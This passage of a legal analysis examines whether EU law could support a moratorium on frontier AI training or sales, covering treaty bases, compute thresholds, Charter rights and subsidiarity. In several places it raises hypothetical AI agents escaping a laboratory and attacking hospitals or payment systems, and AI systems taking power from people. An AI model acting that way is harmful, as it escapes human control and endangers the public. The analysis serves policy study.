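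Swedish Match also complained that the EU banned snus while leaving cigarettes on sale. The Court replied that snus was objectively different from other tobacco products. The Advocate General had argued, more practically, that a ban on cigarettes would drive large numbers of smokers to the black market.

Delhomme approves of how the Court examined the health evidence closely and then left the final choice to the legislature, but he calls its analysis of the market aim "extremely limited". The Court said that national laws would diverge if the EU lifted the ban but, as in 2004, did not explain how the ban helped trade. A market ban on AI models would benefit from the same leniency, but drafters would be unwise to count on it, because the snus ban disturbed little existing trade, whereas a moratorium would stop an activity in which companies and the EU itself are investing heavily.

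Delhomme regrets that the Court examines a member state's public-health restrictions on trade more strictly than the EU's own. In 2015, for instance, the Court told the Scottish courts to consider whether higher taxes would work as well as a minimum price for alcohol. A Danish ban on large training runs could fail a test that an identical EU ban would pass, and the Commission could then no longer cite the Danish ban as evidence for harmonisation.

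### Whether training would move abroad

Euronews reported that sceptical members of the European Parliament object that most leading developers are outside Europe. In court, a challenger might use this point to argue that a training ban would achieve little, because there is little frontier training in Europe to stop. The challenger might instead argue that a ban would do harm, by sending the few European runs to countries where EU inspectors have no powers.

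The argument that a moratorium would be futile would probably fail on its own, because a law need not solve a whole problem to be suitable. A moratorium would at least prevent an agent from escaping from a laboratory in Finland, and it would cover runs in the planned gigafactories. The argument that it would do harm is more serious, because it resembles the Advocate General's reason for leaving cigarettes on sale. If developers' contracts and site plans showed that the same runs would take place abroad with weaker safeguards, the EU would have to explain why it preferred that outcome.

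The 2018 judgment helps the EU where a moratorium's effect is unclear. Delhomme points out that the Court applied the precautionary principle to doubts about whether a policy would work, as well as to doubts about the hazard. Nobody could say whether lifting the snus ban would improve public health, so the legislature was free to decide. The EU could argue the same for a pause on AI training, since it is uncertain how American and Chinese laboratories would respond. That argument works only while the question is open, and a few published relocation plans might settle it.

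Supporters reply that access to the EU market gives Europe leverage over foreign developers. Of the three measures, only the market ban would use that leverage. To end Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added privacy notices and an opt-out. But in July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a forthcoming model from the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. These disputes suggest that companies will make small changes to keep European customers, but giving up the next generation of models would be a much larger concession. The leverage is therefore more likely to secure testing or inspections than to stop a training run.

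A bolder drafter could use the whole market as leverage:

"No provider shall place any general-purpose AI model on the Union market while that provider, or another company in its group, is carrying out anywhere a training run that exceeds the threshold in Annex I."

There is some precedent for such a clause. In 2011 the Court let the EU charge airlines for the emissions of entire flights to and from its airports, including the parts flown over the ocean or other countries, because the EU could set conditions for using those airports. But each of those flights landed in or left the EU, whereas a training run in California may have no connection with the modest model that the same company sells in Paris. The clause would also take ordinary models off the market to influence conduct elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of free circulation for models below the threshold.

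Whether a ban limited to European data centres is suitable depends heavily on how the recitals describe its aim. It looks weak as a way to lower the global risk from frontier AI, but it is plainly suitable for preventing dangerous training in the EU and stopping national rules from diverging. The narrower aim, however, leaves fewer benefits to set against the burden on developers.

### Milder measures

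A milder alternative makes a ban disproportionate only if it would achieve the aim about as well. The company in the snus case could hardly name such an alternative, because no label or age limit keeps a product away from people as completely as a ban does. Opponents of a moratorium can point to more plausible alternatives.

Full enforcement of the AI Act is the obvious alternative to the market ban, because the Commission can already order the withdrawal of a particular model. Whether that is enough depends on how the developer releases the model. Acting case by case may work well if customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut them off within hours. But once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A ban in advance is therefore easier to justify for open-weight models, and a drafter worried about necessity could begin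 with those. Enforcing the Act is a much weaker alternative to the training ban, because the Act barely covers models that a developer keeps to itself.

Another option is compulsory testing with a power to block release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal written mainly for the US government in June 2026, would require frontier developers to test their models, publish risk reports, submit to an independent evaluator and secure the whole environment in which they work. The government could block or deter dangerous deployments, with penalties tied to global revenue. A challenger could argue that this is a complete and less restrictive system. The EU could answer that this system takes effect mostly at deployment, and that Anthropic itself describes the measures for handling loss of control as less developed than those for biological and cyber risks.

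A proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pose a greater problem for the training ban. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then limit the share spent on making models more capable. In their example, the limit cuts this share from 64% to 19%, and the rest of the computing power goes to customers, safeguards and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

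This cap is milder than a training ban, since no data centre has to stand idle. It may also deal better with self-improvement, because it covers the thousands of smaller experiments that a ban on large runs would miss. In response, the EU could cite Larsen and Dean's own view that the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking power from people. The cap would also restrict research that never leads to a sale, so it would face the same problem under Article 114 as the training ban.

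Authorising training runs one by one, as the conditional pause does, is also a milder alternative to the training ban. To be necessary, the ban must therefore serve some aim better than the pause does. Under the pause, an authority that believed no available test could show a large run to be safe could refuse each application for that reason, and the developer would still have a chance to prove it wrong. This weakens any argument from the ban's supporters that hearings would waste time without such a test. Of the three measures, the training ban is the most vulnerable to challenge on necessity and the conditional pause the least.

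### Whether computing power can define a ban

All three measures depend on the threshold in Annex I. Under the AI Act, the 10²⁵-operation threshold creates only a presumption. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under a ban, the same threshold alone would determine what is lawful.

Anthropic's disclosures of 4 December 2026 make that harder to defend. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, said most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that computing power tracks the frontier less well than people expect because much of the recent progress has come from better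 algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, reports that he also said a threshold of 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. If so, a ban at that level would cover the models at the top of the range but miss many of those just below them.

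Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would make a market ban too broad. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended that figure for large developers since June, but the company wants a duty to test and report, for which the figure is suitable. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so a ban at 10²⁵ would prohibit new models no more capable than ones Europeans have used for years. A ban at 10²⁶ would avoid this but allow models far more dangerous than GPT-4. No figure between the two avoids both problems, because the same amount of computing power produces more capable models each year.

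If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ a year later. Training it would then be lawful under a threshold of 10²⁶, though the model would be no safer. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on regulatory definitions, also questions whether those definitions can last as training becomes more efficient.

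The Court has often accepted partly arbitrary limits, such as ten rounds in a rifle magazine or 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre. Computing power has the great practical advantage that an authority can measure it before training starts. But the danger of training with 10²⁶ operations will change over the next five years, unlike the danger of a ten-round magazine.

The threshold also raises a question of equal treatment. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If he is right, a competitor might need twice the computing power to produce an equally capable model, and the law could ban the competitor's model but allow Anthropic's. Swedish Match lost a similar complaint because snus and cigarettes were different products, but two models with the same abilities and risks are much harder to distinguish.

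Other measures also have faults. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. It is also hard to compare between laboratories and easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

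Computing power still tracks danger well enough to decide which developers must report and submit to tests. It does not track it well enough to serve for long as the only test of what is prohibited. The Court might well accept a fixed threshold in the year of its adoption, given how lenient the review is, but the threshold would become harder to defend each year. A drafter could make it expire:

"The threshold in Annex I shall cease to apply after twelve months unless the Commission confirms, based on published evaluations, that models above it pose a materially greater risk than models below it."

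The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP training-compute threshold. Copying that power into a ban would be risky, because Article 290 TFEU reserves the essential elements of a law to the legislature, and the threshold would largely determine what the ban prohibits. The expiry clause avoids most of this problem, since the Commission could prolong the ban but not widen its scope.

### Research, business and property

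Article 52(1) of the Charter, as quoted by FRA, allows the law to limit a right only if the limit respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to the protection of other people's rights. Public safety is clearly such an aim, so most of the dispute would be about necessity and essence.

Article 13 of the Charter protects scientific research and academic freedom. The Court applied it in 2020 in ruling against Hungarian conditions on foreign universities, which had led the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna. A university that wanted to train a very large model on a public supercomputer could make a respectable claim under Article 13. The protection is less certain for a company's secret product research, because the Court has said little about such research. An exemption for universities would answer much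 of the objection, but a blanket exemption would reopen the gap for models that nobody sells. A better exemption would allow large training runs for safety research under containment and outside inspection.

The freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter gives companies limited protection, because the Court allows public authorities to restrict it in many ways. In *Pillbox* it rejected claims under Articles 16 and 17 from a seller that could still make and market e-cigarettes. Under a moratorium, an AI company could still sell its existing models, train smaller ones and rent out its machines. A start-up founded only to build frontier models would be affected more severely, but its claim would probably still fail, since the Court has upheld complete bans on products.

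Article 17 protects property, but not against lost sales. In *Swedish Match AB and Swedish Match UK Ltd v Secretary of State* (2004), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that nobody owns a share of a market. Chips, buildings and weights are property, but a moratorium would control their use without taking them away, and Article 17 guarantees compensation only for deprivation. Even the destruction of property does not always require compensation. In 2003 the Court upheld EU rules under which two Scottish fish farms had to destroy diseased stock without being compensated.

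The cost of a moratorium rises with its length. If chips worth 1 billion euros lose their value evenly over four years, six months of complete idleness would cost their owner 125 million euros. The loss would be smaller if the owner could use them for other work. If an authority renewed a six-month pause six times, idle chips would lose most of their value, and a judge might begin to see the pause as a deprivation of property. An order to delete a finished model's weights would be even closer to deprivation.

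Compensation could thus strengthen a moratorium even where the Charter does not require it. Companies that had invested in the gigafactories at the EU's invitation would be the best candidates, because they could argue that the EU had encouraged them to build facilities and then barred them from using them. Paying every developer would be expensive and would reward those who had begun a large run just before the law took effect. A transition period for runs already under way would cost much less, but it would encourage developers to start runs early unless the law set the cut-off at the date of the Commission's proposal.

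Patients might sue as well. The New Nicotine Alliance argued that the snus ban violated the right to health by depriving smokers of a safer product, and a patients' group could make the same argument against a pause that delayed new drugs. The Court replied that smokers had other ways to quit. Delhomme thinks the Court went too far, because in his view a ban would breach the right to health if snus were proved to be the best way to quit. The patients' argument is weaker for now, since laboratories could keep using existing models and nobody can show which cure a future model would help find. A narrow exemption for medical systems would weaken it further, if drafters could stop general-purpose models from qualifying.

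### Subsidiarity and the national parliaments

The EU shares competence over the internal market with the member states, so subsidiarity applies. The EU must show that national action would not be enough and that the scale or effects of the problem make common action better. The cross-border argument is that a member state cannot protect itself by regulating only its own territory. An agent that escapes from a data centre in Finland can attack a hospital in Portugal, and a Portuguese ban on training would not prevent it.

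In the snus case, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that member states might protect health better on their own, but found that separate national rules would defeat the market aim, which was enough to satisfy subsidiarity. It had reasoned similarly in *Philip Morris*. Delhomme objects that subsidiarity then could never block harmonisation, because only the EU can harmonise. He would prefer the Court to actually compare how well the EU and the member states can protect health, especially where habits such as tobacco use vary between countries. A moratorium would do reasonably well even on his stricter test, since the danger from a frontier model does not depend on local habits.

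Two subsidiarity objections remain. One is that the problem is global and therefore too large for the EU as well. That objection belongs under suitability, because subsidiarity compares the EU only with its member states. The other is that if every data centre able to train a frontier model were in three or four member states, those states could stop the training themselves. The EU could reply that none of them would want to go first and lose investment to the others. The Court has not yet annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity, and it is unlikely to annul a moratorium on that ground.

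National parliaments can object earlier, by sending a reasoned opinion that a Commission proposal breaches subsidiarity within eight weeks of receiving it. Each country has two votes, split between the chambers if its parliament has two, for a total of 54. If the objections reach a third of the votes, or 18, the Commission must review the proposal under the "yellow card" procedure.

A stronger version of this procedure applies to laws under the ordinary legislative procedure, including those based on Article 114. If objections reach a majority of national parliaments' votes (28) and the Commission keeps its proposal, the European Parliament can reject it on subsidiarity grounds by a majority of votes cast, or the Council can do so by 55% of its members.

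National parliaments produced three yellow cards between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew the first proposal, on the right to strike, while denying any breach of subsidiarity. It kept the other two, on a European public prosecutor and on workers sent abroad by their employers, and versions of both became law. A yellow card against a moratorium would therefore be mainly a political warning, although the Commission could learn from it early which governments might form a blocking minority in the Council. A ban that Parliament and the Council inserted during negotiations would largely avoid this procedure, but it would look much more like the lorry rule that the Court annulled in 2024.

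## Article 352 and the other treaty powers

Article 114 gives the least support to a ban on training models that nobody intends to sell. Article 352 TFEU, the flexibility clause, seems designed for such gaps, because it lets the EU pursue a treaty objective when "the Treaties have not provided the necessary powers". Under the Court's case law, those words also limit the clause to cases where no other article gives the power. The European Parliament's *Statute for a European cooperative society* (2003) records a parliamentary committee invoking this case law in a dispute about cooperatives. Supporters of a moratorium would therefore have to consider the more specific articles first. They would also have a political reason to do so, since most of those articles need only a qualified majority in the Council, while Article 352 gives every government a veto.

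### How the Court chooses between legal bases

The Council's lawyers applied the centre-of-gravity test to the AI Act. Under this test, a measure's main aim determines its legal basis. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly* traces the test to a 1991 judgment, C-70/88.

The facts of that case resemble a market ban on AI models. After the Chernobyl accident, the Council provided for maximum levels of radioactive contamination in food and banned the sale of food that exceeded them. It relied on a Euratom Treaty article on radiation protection, which gave the Parliament only an advisory role. The Parliament sued, arguing that a rule on what shops may sell belonged under the internal-market article. The Court disagreed, holding that the regulation existed to protect the public from radiation. The sales ban merely made the limits effective, so any harmonisation of trading conditions was incidental.

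The treaties have no article on protecting people from dangerous software, which helps explain why so much EU safety law rests on Article 114. If they had one, a market ban on frontier models could well have to rest on that article instead.

In the Titanium Dioxide case, the Court refused to combine two legal bases because requiring unanimity in the Council would have left the Parliament without a meaningful role. But in a 2009 case about EU payments to the International Fund for Ireland (C-166/07), it held that the legislature should have cited both a regional-policy article and the predecessor of Article 352, giving the Parliament its full role and requiring the Council to be unanimous.

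A law on frontier models might copy that arrangement, using Article 114 for models meant for sale and Article 352 for the rest. But a single government could then block the whole law, including the part that needs only a qualified majority. Two separate laws would avoid this.

### The more specific powers

Article 192 allows the EU to pursue the environmental aims in Article 191, which include protecting human health and using natural resources prudently. The Parliament and the Council normally decide under the ordinary procedure, with a qualified majority in the Council, although taxes, land use and major choices about energy supply require unanimity. Article 193 lets member states keep stricter rules, so an environmental law would leave room for national moratoria. Article 192 could support a training ban only if the main aim were to save resources. On rough assumptions (chips that perform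 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, cooling included), a run of 10²⁶ operations uses nearly 100 gigawatt-hours, about a year's electricity for 28,000 households. If the aim were to reduce that consumption, there would be no reason to exempt a data centre that used as much electricity for video streaming. A threshold based on what models can do would show that the real aim was safety. The conditional pause has the same problem, and the market ban has even less to do with the environment.

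Article 207 covers trade with countries outside the EU. The power is exclusive, so only the EU may legislate, and it does so through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Lisbon Treaty extended the power to trade in services, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) explained in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009). The EU has used it to prohibit imports and exports of equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture, and to require export licences for software with both civil and military uses. It could therefore support a ban on importing models trained in California, or a licence requirement for sending weights abroad. An import ban would achieve much of the market ban's purpose, because most leading developers are outside the EU. But it would leave a Paris developer free to sell the same kind of model in Paris, and that difference in treatment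 would be hard to defend under world trade rules. If the ban also covered domestic sales, foreign trade would no longer be its main subject. Article 207 does not cover training within the EU.

Article 182(5), on the European research area, uses the ordinary legislative procedure, but none of the three model measures would help establish that area. The EU has more freedom over its own research money. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, does not fund work aimed at human reproductive cloning, and the EU could likewise refuse to pay for training runs above a threshold. This condition would bind universities that depend on grants but would not affect a company with its own funds.

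Article 122, on economic difficulties, offers the fastest procedure. Its first paragraph lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in a spirit of solidarity, particularly if supplies of some product run short. Its second allows financial help for a member state hit by exceptional events. The Council decides by qualified majority on a Commission proposal, and the Parliament has no vote. In 2022 the Council adopted a regulation on saving gas 16 days after the Commission proposed it. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly* describes how Article 122 became the basis for a scheme against unemployment and the EU's recovery fund during the pandemic. In December 2025 the Council used it to block the return of Russian central-bank assets indefinitely, so that no government could release them by vetoing the six-monthly renewal of sanctions.

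Of the three measures, only the conditional pause could plausibly be based on Article 122, and only for a short time after an accident. If escaped agents had disabled payment systems in several countries, a temporary halt to the largest training runs might count as a response to the economic situation. That would be much harder to argue for a halt meant to prevent a disaster that had not yet begun, when the only measurable economic effect was the cost of the halt itself.

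Articles 168 and 173, on public health and industry, also use the ordinary procedure, but both exclude harmonisation of national laws. Under Article 168 the EU can support monitoring and early warning of serious cross-border threats to health, so it could fund laboratories to watch for AI-designed pathogens, but it could not use the article to stop the training of the model. Article 173 aims to make European industry more competitive and encourage innovation, and a pause would work against both aims. The 2023 Chips Act, which promotes semiconductor production, needed Article 114 alongside Article 173 for the parts that went beyond support. Article 352 cannot be used to get around these exclusions.

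### The objective a moratorium would serve

No specific treaty power covers AI training as such, so Article 352 remains a possibility. It requires that EU action be necessary, within the framework of the policies the treaties define, to attain one of the treaties' objectives (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016).

The list of EU objectives in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union does not include protecting people from dangerous technology. The nearest phrase is in Article 3(1), on promoting peace, the EU's values and the well-being of its peoples. But in a declaration annexed to the Lisbon Treaty, the governments ruled out using Article 352 for measures that pursue only the aims in Article 3(1). According to the declaration, a measure under Article 352 must serve the objectives in Article 3(2) or 3(3), or those in Article 3(5)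 that concern external action such as trade and development aid. A declaration is not a treaty article, but the Court can use it to interpret one, and it would be hard to ignore here.

Article 3(2) covers an area of freedom, security and justice, which in context means borders, asylum and crime. The treaties provide separate powers for these. Article 3(3) is more promising because it includes the internal market and "the sustainable development of Europe". However, it also requires the EU to promote scientific and technological advance, which a challenger would certainly cite against a moratorium.

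The best treaty objective to invoke is probably the functioning of the internal market, supported by sustainable development. The recitals could explain that companies in every member state trade over the same networks, payment systems and cloud services, and that an AI agent outside anyone's control could disable them everywhere at once. This keeps the focus on the hazard while tying it to a treaty objective. The weakness is that almost any disaster would disrupt trade, so if disruption were enough, the list of objectives would hardly limit the use of Article 352.

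Governments have argued before about what counts as an objective. In 1994 the Council asked the Court whether the European Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Lexploria's text of the resulting Opinion 2/94, the Commission called respect for human rights a "transverse objective" and argued that the treaty's preamble could help identify objectives. Austria cited the preamble's reference to peace and liberty. France, Spain, Portugal, Ireland and the United Kingdom replied that human rights were missing from the articles that listed the Community's aims. The Court decided the case on another ground and left this dispute open, but the Lisbon declaration has since moved the law closer to those five states' stricter view.

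The Council once used the predecessor of Article 352 broadly. It adopted the 1979 Birds Directive solely on that basis, because the treaty had no environmental article until 1987. The preamble connected bird conservation with better living conditions and the harmonious development of economic activities. The directive is the closest precedent for a training ban under Article 352, because it prohibited people from deliberately killing or capturing wild birds whether or not they meant to sell them. But the directive predates Opinion 2/94 by 17 years, and the Court might not accept the same reasoning now.

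### Existing policies and necessity

Until 2009, a measure under the flexibility clause also had to relate to the operation of the common market. The Lisbon Treaty instead required the measure to fall within the framework of EU policies. The Bundesverfassungsgericht considered this framework so wide that the clause could create a power to act in almost any field the treaties cover, except foreign policy. A moratorium could fall within internal-market policy, or perhaps consumer protection policy. But a university's private experiment has little to do with consumers, and research policy is about supporting science.

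The necessity condition concerns whether the EU has to act at all. The treaties do not define it, and the Court would probably leave the Council much discretion. The main argument for necessity would be the same as for subsidiarity, that an agent in Finland could attack a hospital in Portugal. Opponents would answer that the EU has not yet tried a reporting duty or compulsory evaluations for unreleased models. A strong case that such rules would suffice would weaken the claim that a ban under Article 352 is necessary.

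### When Article 352 is correct and Article 114 is not

A case about cooperatives, which are businesses owned by their members, shows where the line between Articles 114 and 352 falls. In July 2003 the Council created the European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives that operate in several member states. According to the regulation's recitals, on EUR-Lex, legal and administrative difficulties were hampering cross-border cooperation.

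The Council had based the regulation on the predecessor of Article 352, which then gave the European Parliament only a right to be heard. The Parliament wanted a full say and voted 440 to 12 to use the predecessor of Article 114 instead. It argued that the regulation was essentially meant to harmonise national laws and so reduce legal obstacles in the market. The Parliament sued when the Council kept its original legal basis.

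The Parliament lost in the Court of Justice's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2006), case C-436/03. The Court held, as quoted by Gros Verheyde, that the regulation created a new form of cooperative "superimposed on national forms" and did not approximate national laws. National rules on cooperatives, such as Germany's and Italy's, stayed as they were, and founders gained one more option. For similar reasons, the EU had used the flexibility clause in 1993 to create an EU trade mark that exists alongside national ones.

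On the same day, the Court rejected a British argument that the EU should have used the flexibility clause, now Article 352, to set up its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It held that the internal-market article, now Article 114, was sufficient because the agency's advice supported laws that already harmonised national rules. A body that helped national authorities apply common rules on training would likewise belong under Article 114. Under the later short-selling judgment, such a body could also take some binding decisions.

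Unlike the European Cooperative Society, which added an option for businesses, a moratorium would take one away from developers by overriding national laws that allow large training runs. If those laws differ in a way that affects the internal market, or soon will, an EU ban would count as approximation and Article 114 would be the right basis. Otherwise, Article 352 becomes available. That is roughly the position in late 2026, with no known national limits on frontier training and little sign of any.

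If supporters of using Article 352 proved that divergent national laws were about to disrupt the market, they would show that Article 114 was available, which would exclude Article 352. If they made no argument about the market, they might lose the only treaty objective that fits. To be consistent, they would have to argue that a common ban would protect the market from a shared danger, even though national laws do not obstruct trade. This argument might work for a training ban, but it would not work for the market ban, because the EU has already harmonised the sale of AI models and can amend those rules under Article 114.

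The EU's merger rules are a useful precedent for the conditional pause, which would need a similar procedure. Since 1989, companies above certain turnover thresholds have had to notify the Commission of a merger and wait for its approval before completing it. The Council based the merger regulation partly on the flexibility clause, because the treaty's articles on cartels and dominant companies did not give it all the powers it wanted. However, mergers fell within an established competition policy, and no comparable policy exists for private research.

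### Votes, notices and bars

Article 352 requires unanimity in the Council and the consent of the Parliament. Under Article 238(4), abstentions do not prevent unanimity, so a government that disliked a moratorium but did not want to be blamed for blocking it could usually let it pass by abstaining. The Parliament can accept or reject the text but has no formal right to amend it, whereas under Article 114 it legislates jointly with the Council.

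The Commission must also use the subsidiarity procedure to draw national parliaments' attention to a proposal under Article 352. This adds little in law, because parliaments receive all draft EU laws anyway. The right-to-strike proposal that drew the first yellow card in 2012 was based on Article 352. The Commission withdrew it, saying it was unlikely to win enough support in the Parliament and the Council. The stronger version of the yellow card does not apply, since it covers only the ordinary legislative procedure.

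Article 352(3) forbids harmonisation where the treaties exclude it, which could be a bigger obstacle than supporters of a moratorium expect. Besides health and industry, the treaties exclude harmonisation in civil protection under Article 196, which concerns "preventing and protecting against natural or man-made disasters". A challenger could argue that this includes preventing an AI catastrophe. The EU would reply that civil protection in practice means fire services, rescue teams and disaster planning, and that the exclusion applies to that policy field rather than to every law with a protective effect. Many EU laws on dangerous chemicals and industrial plants, for example, also prevent disasters. The reply is good, but it works better for a law with its own market or environmental purpose than for one whose recitals are mainly about catastrophe.

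Article 352(4) bars using the article to pursue objectives of the common foreign and security policy. A moratorium meant to give the EU a bargaining position with Washington and Beijing, or to keep weapons out of hostile hands, would therefore be vulnerable to challenge. Drafters should leave both aims out of the recitals and exempt training for military purposes, as the AI Act exempts military systems.

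### The limits in Opinion 2/94 and Kadi

In Opinion 2/94 of March 1996, the Court held that the flexibility clause cannot widen the EU's powers beyond the general framework that the treaties create, particularly the provisions on the EU's tasks and activities. It also held that the clause cannot support measures that would "in substance" amend the treaty without following the amendment procedure.

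The Court thought the Community needed a treaty amendment to join the human-rights convention. It accepted that respect for human rights was already a condition of lawful Community action. But joining would have placed the Community within a separate international system and brought the whole convention into Community law. The Court thought a change with such fundamental institutional effects had "constitutional significance".

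A training ban would not give a foreign court authority over the EU or change the balance between its institutions. The other limit is harder to satisfy, because the ban would give the EU control over private research that leads to no product, and a challenger could fairly ask which of the EU's existing tasks that belongs to. A narrow two-year ban tied to the AI Act's definitions would be easier to defend than a permanent agency with authority over all advanced computing, which would look much more like a new field of EU policy.

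*Kadi* (C-402/05 P), decided in September 2008, shows how the clause can extend an existing power. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the Al Barakaat foundation after the UN Security Council listed them as associates of al-Qaeda. The treaty then allowed economic sanctions against countries, but not against individuals with no connection to a government, so the Council based the freeze on the flexibility clause together with the articles on sanctions.

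The Court held that a foreign-policy objective could not by itself justify using the clause, because foreign policy lay outside the Community treaty. It nevertheless upheld the legal basis because the articles on sanctions implied a Community objective of making economic measures available for foreign-policy purposes, and the clause merely extended those measures to more people. The Court also found a link with the common market, since separate national asset freezes could have disrupted capital movements and distorted competition.

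Supporters of a training ban would present it as the same kind of extension as in *Kadi*, from developers who sell models to developers who do not. The comparison is imperfect because the conduct subject to sanctions in *Kadi* stayed the same and only the list of targets grew, whereas the AI Act deliberately exempts research before release. Congruence with an existing power would also be easier to show for models that a company uses internally to build products than for experiments with no commercial use.

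The Court still annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat, because the EU had given them no reasons and no hearing. Unanimous support in the Council would not excuse an EU body that suspended a training run without giving the developer reasons and a hearing.

### Why Germany needs a law before it can vote yes

The Lisbon Treaty's wider flexibility clause was controversial in Germany before it took effect. Several complainants asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop ratification. On 30 June 2009 the court found the treaty compatible with the German constitution but the accompanying law on parliament's role inadequate. According to the court's official summary, Germany could not deposit its ratification until that law was improved.

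The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, was worried that Article 352 loosened the principle of conferral. In its view, the clause allowed substantial changes to the treaties' foundations without requiring any national legislature's approval. The Commission only had to draw national parliaments' attention to a proposal, which the court considered insufficient. It therefore ruled that Germany must pass a law before each use of the clause. The judges were unanimous on the outcome of the case and divided seven to one on the reasoning.

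The legislature complied within three months. Section 8 of the Bundestag's *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, the act on parliament's responsibility for European integration, forbids the German minister to approve a measure under Article 352, or to abstain, until such a law has entered into force. Without the law, the minister "must reject the proposal". If parliament does not act, Germany therefore has to veto a measure that a government elsewhere could let pass by abstaining. The legal database lexmea still lists section 8 in the statute's table of contents.

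The German law must satisfy Article 23(1) of the constitution, so both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must consent. If the measure in substance altered or supplemented the constitution, each chamber would need a two-thirds majority. A temporary training ban probably would not have that effect, though a developer could argue that an EU power to stop research affects the constitution's guarantee of scientific freedom.

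Niedobitek (2009) doubted that the German constitutional court's demands on the German government were compatible with the Lisbon Treaty, because the treaty determines how national parliaments take part. The objection is reasonable as a matter of EU law, but it would not help the Council much. A German minister who voted yes without an authorising law would be breaking a German statute, and opponents would go to the constitutional court within days.

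### What this means for timing and a single veto

If an accident in January led the Commission to propose a conditional pause under Article 352 in February, national parliaments would have eight weeks to object. The Council would have to settle the text early, because the German parliament needs to know what it is approving, and a significant change afterwards might require another law. The German bill would then have to pass both chambers. This can happen within a summer when everybody wants it to, as with the 2009 statute, but many bills take half a year or more, and unfinished ones lapse at a federal election. Adoption before the autumn would be optimistic, whereas the gas regulation of 2022 took 16 days.

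Renewal is a greater problem. If the Council itself had to renew the pause every six months under Article 352, Germany would need a new law each time. The original regulation should therefore let the Commission renew the pause, on criteria that the Council has fixed in advance. The Commission should be able to update the threshold on the same basis. Amending the regulation to change it would again require unanimity and a German law, so one government could keep the threshold in force after new training methods had made it obsolete. An expiry date would prevent that, but the same government could then let the whole moratorium lapse.

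Every other government also has a veto, with or without a special statute. Governments that do not want to use it can ask for exemptions for a national company or a gigafactory on their territory, and these exemptions could leave the moratorium restricting nobody. In 2008 the Commission used the flexibility clause to propose a European private company, a simple legal form for small businesses. Governments never reached unanimity, and the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2014. A halt to frontier training would be more contentious, especially after the leaders' meeting in Dublin.

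A Council majority might cite Article 114 for the whole moratorium to avoid using Article 352, but this would carry a further risk in Germany. The Bundesverfassungsgericht reserves the right to declare an EU act inapplicable in Germany if it clearly exceeds the powers Germany has transferred, and it did so in 2020 over a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. Opponents could argue that the Council had chosen Article 114 to avoid the German law that must be passed before Germany can approve a measure under Article 352. They would have to show that the EU had clearly exceeded its powers, which the court has rarely found.

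### The argument for reviving Article 352

Some scholars think the EU should use the flexibility clause more in digital regulation despite these obstacles. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly* points out that the treaties contain no specific power to regulate digital technology, because they were written early in the digital era. The EU has filled the gap with Article 114, which has become the default legal basis for laws on platforms, crypto-assets and AI and has displaced more specific powers. The paper proposes Article 352 as a more honest alternative, since legislators would not have to pretend that a law based on it has a market purpose.

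On this view, the unanimity rule is partly an advantage. A law that all 27 governments accept has more legitimacy than one that a majority imposes, particularly when it takes the EU into a new field. Jääskinen made a similar point about short selling, where he thought Article 352 would have opened "an important channel for enhanced democratic input". The reasoning fits a moratorium well, because some countries would have to give up investment to avert a danger that their voters may judge differently. The article concedes that governments can also use their vetoes to weaken a measure until the most reluctant of them will accept it.

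Its answer to Opinion 2/94 is less convincing for AI than for digital finance. It argues that using Article 352 for digital finance would extend the EU's existing financial powers to new technology without altering the constitutional order. The EU has economic and monetary policy powers to extend in that way, but it has no general power over private research or public safety. A moratorium would therefore have to build on the EU's internal market powers, which offer a weaker basis the fewer links a training run has with any market. Konstadinides (2012), in a study of Article 352's inherent limits, places the clause within a longer controversy over how EU competence has expanded beyond conferral.

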